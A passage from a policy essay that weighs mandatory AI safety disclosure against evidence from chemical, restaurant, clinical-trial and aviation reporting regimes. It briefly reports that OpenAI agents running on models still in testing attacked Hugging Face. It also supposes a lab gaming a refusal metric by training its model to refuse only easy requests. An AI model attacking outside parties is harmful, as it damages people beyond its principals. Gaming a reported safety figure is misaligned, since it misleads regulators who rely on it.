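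Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

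They suggest that membership worked partly as insurance. After an accident, a careless company could point to the code it had adopted, and outsiders could not easily tell careless members from careful ones. Nuclear power companies had a similar programme, which one scholar judged highly successful, but it was backed by a regulator. The industry's safety institute twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

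By 2002 the chemical industry had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful voluntary programmes usually have impartial checks and some outside threat to discipline members. AI labs now face such a threat because several states can sue them, but most checks still happen at the labs' invitation.

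### What compulsory pollution reports achieved

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to publish their emissions. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after Bhopal, as The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* recounts, and factories above a certain size must report to it each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The inventory did some good even where it did not make factories cleaner, because it let outsiders discover that a much-praised voluntary programme was not working.

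Reported releases fell after the inventory began, but it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to disclosure. A study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, suggests that researchers had underestimated the benefits of conventional rules on other pollutants.

Companies can also improve the published number without reducing the danger much. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when state governments publicised the data, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel similarly found that when the government added chemicals to the list, large firms cut their total emissions but did not significantly cut the most harmful ones.

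Suppose a factory releases 1,000 pounds of a mild chemical and 10 pounds of one that is 500 times as toxic. If it eliminates the mild one, its total releases fall by 99% but the harm falls by only 17%. Similarly, an AI lab that had to report how many dangerous requests its model refused could improve its figure without reducing the harm much, by training the model to refuse the easy ones.

Factories also compile their own figures, and the law lets them use estimates. A reported fall in pollution may therefore come from a new way of estimating, and a company that measures carefully may look dirtier than one that does not. King and Lenox raise this possibility about the members of Responsible Care.

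Companies can also shift harm to places the law does not cover. US power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases must report their emissions. According to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*, companies with plants on both sides of that threshold reduced emission rates at the larger plants and raised them by 25% to 60% at the smaller ones. A law that focuses on models released to the public might likewise encourage labs to take more risks with models they keep in-house.

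The most encouraging evidence for California's approach comes from state rules on toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 states made factories review their production and write their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* uses data on about 31,000 plants to compare these states with others, and finds a measurable improvement under the rules. SB 53 similarly makes labs write their own safety frameworks. But a factory that reviews its production can find waste, and cutting that waste may save enough money to cover the cost of doing so. Safeguards against a catastrophe will often bring a lab no such savings.

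### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. The county soon ordered restaurants to display a card with the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the order took effect in January 1998.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) reported that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene had made no difference to revenue before the cards. The scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. Admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% relative to admissions in the rest of California and for other digestive illnesses.

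The hospital result became one of the most influential findings in favour of disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials or commentators had cited the hospital result in 61% of the debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history in the years before Los Angeles introduced its grades, and illness there was already falling when the grades began. The original method showed the same apparent effect in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

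Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still holds when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California. It is not significant compared with the rest of southern California, perhaps because the new rule also led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve. If so, the effect would be very hard to distinguish from the end of an outbreak. In an earlier paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions.

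Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. So the best-known case of successful disclosure is good evidence that customers responded but weak evidence that fewer fell ill. Evidence that disclosure reduces harm will be much harder to get for AI, because catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning.

Where people see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a trial in San Francisco in which the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores. Customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent warning. A few lines of results that businesses can compare across AI models, shown on the page where they buy access, might achieve more than a long system card.

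### A duty that regulators rarely enforced

A 2007 law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials it covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled the question and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked every trial they could identify whose results were due. Of 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% at all by September 2019. The US government reported only 31.4% of its own trials on time, the lowest rate of any sponsor group. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but DeVito and colleagues could not find any.

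The FDA (2026) said 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting rules still had no results on the registry, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The FDA has also refused a petition to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

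The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a law firm's blog, think most failures to disclose come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. They may be right, but patients don't get the information, whatever the cause.

Sponsors did much better at reporting results when they were seeking approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials that supported approvals of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Sponsors posted results on the registry for 10 of 101 trials before the law applied and for all 41 afterwards. The sample is small and other things changed over the same period, but a company that needs the FDA's approval has an obvious reason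 to follow its reporting rules.

Posting a result does not guarantee that it is right. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles about late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. Some were probably trivial, but someone had to compare the two versions to find them.

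### Confidential reporting in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is designed to collect reports of mistakes rather than to shame companies. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report errors and near misses to NASA, which runs the system but cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, although the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

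People therefore have a reason to report incidents that nobody else would have discovered. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports cannot show how often a mistake happens.

Legislators could copy only part of this system for AI. There are thousands of flights every day but only a few leading labs, so removing a company's name might not hide its identity. Anyone reading about 700 agents attacking a model-hosting company would think of OpenAI. Protecting individual employees would be easier to justify than protecting labs. An engineer who admits dismissing an alarm could keep their job while the company remained liable for the damage. Other labs will learn very little from California's confidential incident reports, since the state will publish only totals.

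### Which conditions hold for AI

Disclosure seems to work best when companies report the same things in the same way, someone checks the reports, companies face consequences for failing to comply, and readers can act on the information. At the end of 2026, AI disclosure only partly met these conditions.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Position of AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable measures | Every Los Angeles restaurant had the same kind of grade card | Mostly missing, since labs choose their own tests and thresholds |
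| Verification | The chemical industry's self-assessment did not make members cleaner | Partial, and mostly on terms the labs accept; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Penalties | Many trial sponsors ignored a duty that the FDA seldom enforced | Available in law, but no known penalty under SB 53 |
| Users able to act | Diners could walk past a restaurant with a poor grade | Regulators and large customers have some power; most people at risk have little |

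Labs could make their measures comparable fairly soon, at least for released models, because outside testers such as Gray Swan already run the same benchmarks on many of those models. Comparing labs' internal conduct is much harder, because some labs monitor their agents more closely than others.

Users' ability to act is probably the hardest condition to meet. A diner who ignores a restaurant's bad grade mainly risks their own health. But Hugging Face did not have to be OpenAI's customer for OpenAI's agents to attack it, and a boycott by people who never used the product would achieve nothing. AI disclosure therefore has to rely more on regulators, investors, insurers and staff, who can put pressure on a lab even when the people at risk don't use its products.

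### The case for requiring disclosure

Some labs have joined their critics in supporting compulsory disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it.

Supporters of compulsory disclosure point out that labs know far more about their models than anyone else. Hatheway reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Outsiders therefore often lack the equipment and people to study the models themselves.

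Labs cannot disclose what they do not know, as with Anthropic's inconclusive research on biological weapons. This weakens the case for expecting a precise risk estimate, but not the case for publishing test results. Regulators and customers have good reason to want to know when a lab releases a model without knowing how dangerous it is.

Supporters also argue that the public does not reliably punish a lab that publishes nothing, because people often fail to assume the worst about it. Opponents could answer with evidence from Los Angeles County, where some cities at first let restaurants decide whether to show their hygiene grade. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as in cities where showing the grade was mandatory.

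But those restaurants had already received an official grade on a standard card, and may have expected their city to require them to display it. AI labs receive no such grade. The evidence from Los Angeles therefore suggests a compromise, in which the government tests every lab's models in the same way and each lab decides whether to publish its result.

Requiring every lab to disclose can also remove the competitive disadvantage of candour. Suppose a lab that publishes its incidents would lose 5% of its customers to rivals that publish nothing. If all the labs have to publish, those customers can't switch to a lab that keeps its incidents private, and the lab with the best record may gain customers. This could explain why a lab would support a duty to publish information it had not disclosed voluntarily.

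This advantage disappears if the law leaves out some competitors or lets them count incidents differently. Legislators can reduce this problem by covering every developer of comparable models and requiring each one to say how much of its agents' work it monitors.

### The case against

The White House opposed a Utah bill resembling SB 53, and Matt Schruers' association of technology companies wants one national standard instead of state rules. People outside both groups can also have doubts about compulsory disclosure.

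One objection is that labs will produce paperwork without becoming safer. Responsible Care is evidence for this, as is the factory that reduces the weight of its pollution rather than the harm it causes. Compliance staff may also take money and attention from engineers who would have fixed safety problems. The best evidence against the objection comes from the 14 states, where factories that had to write plans became cleaner. Paperwork can also help outsiders hold labs accountable. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because OpenAI had published its commitments.

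Some information, such as the details of an unrepaired software flaw, is too dangerous to publish. A lab that has to reveal its trade secrets also has less reason to invest in developing them. Legislators can let labs publish redacted documents and send the full versions to a regulator in confidence, but the public then depends on the regulator to read them and act on them. The FDA's record of enforcing a much simpler duty suggests that this dependence is a serious weakness.

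Reporting rules may also burden small developers. DeVito and colleagues found that, among sponsors required to report clinical trials, the odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for those with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. An AI start-up without a legal department might struggle as the less experienced sponsors did.

The state AI laws mostly avoid this problem by applying their main duties only to large companies. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and the power companies' behaviour shows what can happen below a threshold. Requiring a short, standard form from smaller developers would probably be better than requiring a full safety framework or nothing.

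Finally, legislators could lock in the rules too early. Tests of AI models become outdated quickly, and Anthropic has already stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. A law that names a particular benchmark might make labs keep reporting results after every model has passed it. This is a good argument against writing tests into statutes, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure at all, since requirements can be updated. The US government expanded the Toxics Release Inventory over time, and New York's new AI office will have the power to write rules.

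### Why some think disclosure is too weak

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called California's SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. The state has no systematic way to check that labs keep their commitments, so it must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A lab could state in its published framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. SB 53 does not require a lab to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use, and it does not give the state emergency powers.

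The group's point about updating the law applies mainly to Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its mistakes, but a federal law might stay unchanged for many years. The group therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which companies and incidents the law covers and to set safety standards based on the industry's best practices.

A defender of SB 53 could reply that hardly any lab would state in its published framework that it does nothing, because customers and journalists would notice. That is probably true, but less so of a vague framework, and the first accusation against OpenAI depended partly on ambiguous wording. Defenders can also argue that disclosure gives legislators the facts they need to write better rules later. Americans for Responsible Innovation would presumably agree, since it doesn't object to starting with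 disclosure, only to stopping there.

Several people who helped shape California's policy agree that disclosure is not enough. The group quotes Governor Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as well as the expert report he commissioned, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar. That report cites the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the evidence, as a reason for independent verification.

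### Proposals that go further

Audits have the broadest support. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants them in federal law, Amodei has also proposed them, and Illinois has already passed an audit requirement. An auditor can check whether a lab follows its framework without publishing sensitive information. But Responsible Care's codes listed practices for companies to follow without specifying how much pollution they had to cut, so a factory could have passed an audit while still polluting heavily. An AI audit has the same limitation unless someone other than the lab sets the standard.

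Hatheway wants independent institutes, based at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and funding from governments and philanthropists. They would test models before and after release and publish the results. Labs would find it harder to influence these institutes than auditors they pay. But the institutes would still need access to unreleased models, which labs can refuse unless the law requires them to grant it.

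Under a licensing system, companies would need the government's permission to develop the most powerful models. Altman supported this in 2023 but has since come to favour lighter regulation. New York's registration rule is much weaker than a licence because developers do not have to prove that they are competent. The power to withdraw a licence would give a regulator leverage over developers. Licensing would also protect established labs from new competitors, so critics who already suspect the labs of wanting that would have reason to worry.

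**Pre-release approval** applies to each model rather than to the company. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering forming a group of officials and executives to develop ways for the government to vet new models. Hatheway objected that such a review might not be able to stop a release, and that the companies under review would help design it. Amodei would let the government block dangerous AI.

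The record of drug trials shows an advantage of requiring approval that its supporters could emphasize more. Companies that needed the FDA's permission reported their results, while many other sponsors ignored the same duty. A regulator that can delay a valuable product can get information without suing anyone.

Approval also has serious drawbacks. The government would need testers as skilled as the labs' own, and a mistaken approval could give the public false confidence. Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. To prevent that kind of incident, a regulator would have to set rules for training and internal testing as well.

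**Liability** would leave safety decisions to the labs but make them pay for the harm they cause. Lina Khan thinks existing liability law already does some of this, and California's nuisance claim against OpenAI will test a related idea. One advantage is that regulators don't have to guess in advance which safeguards work, because a lab that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

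Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a lab could pay at most $200 billion, and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab can expect to pay only $2 billion, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Legislators could require labs to insure the rest, but insurers might be unable to cover it, as Anthropic has warned its investors.
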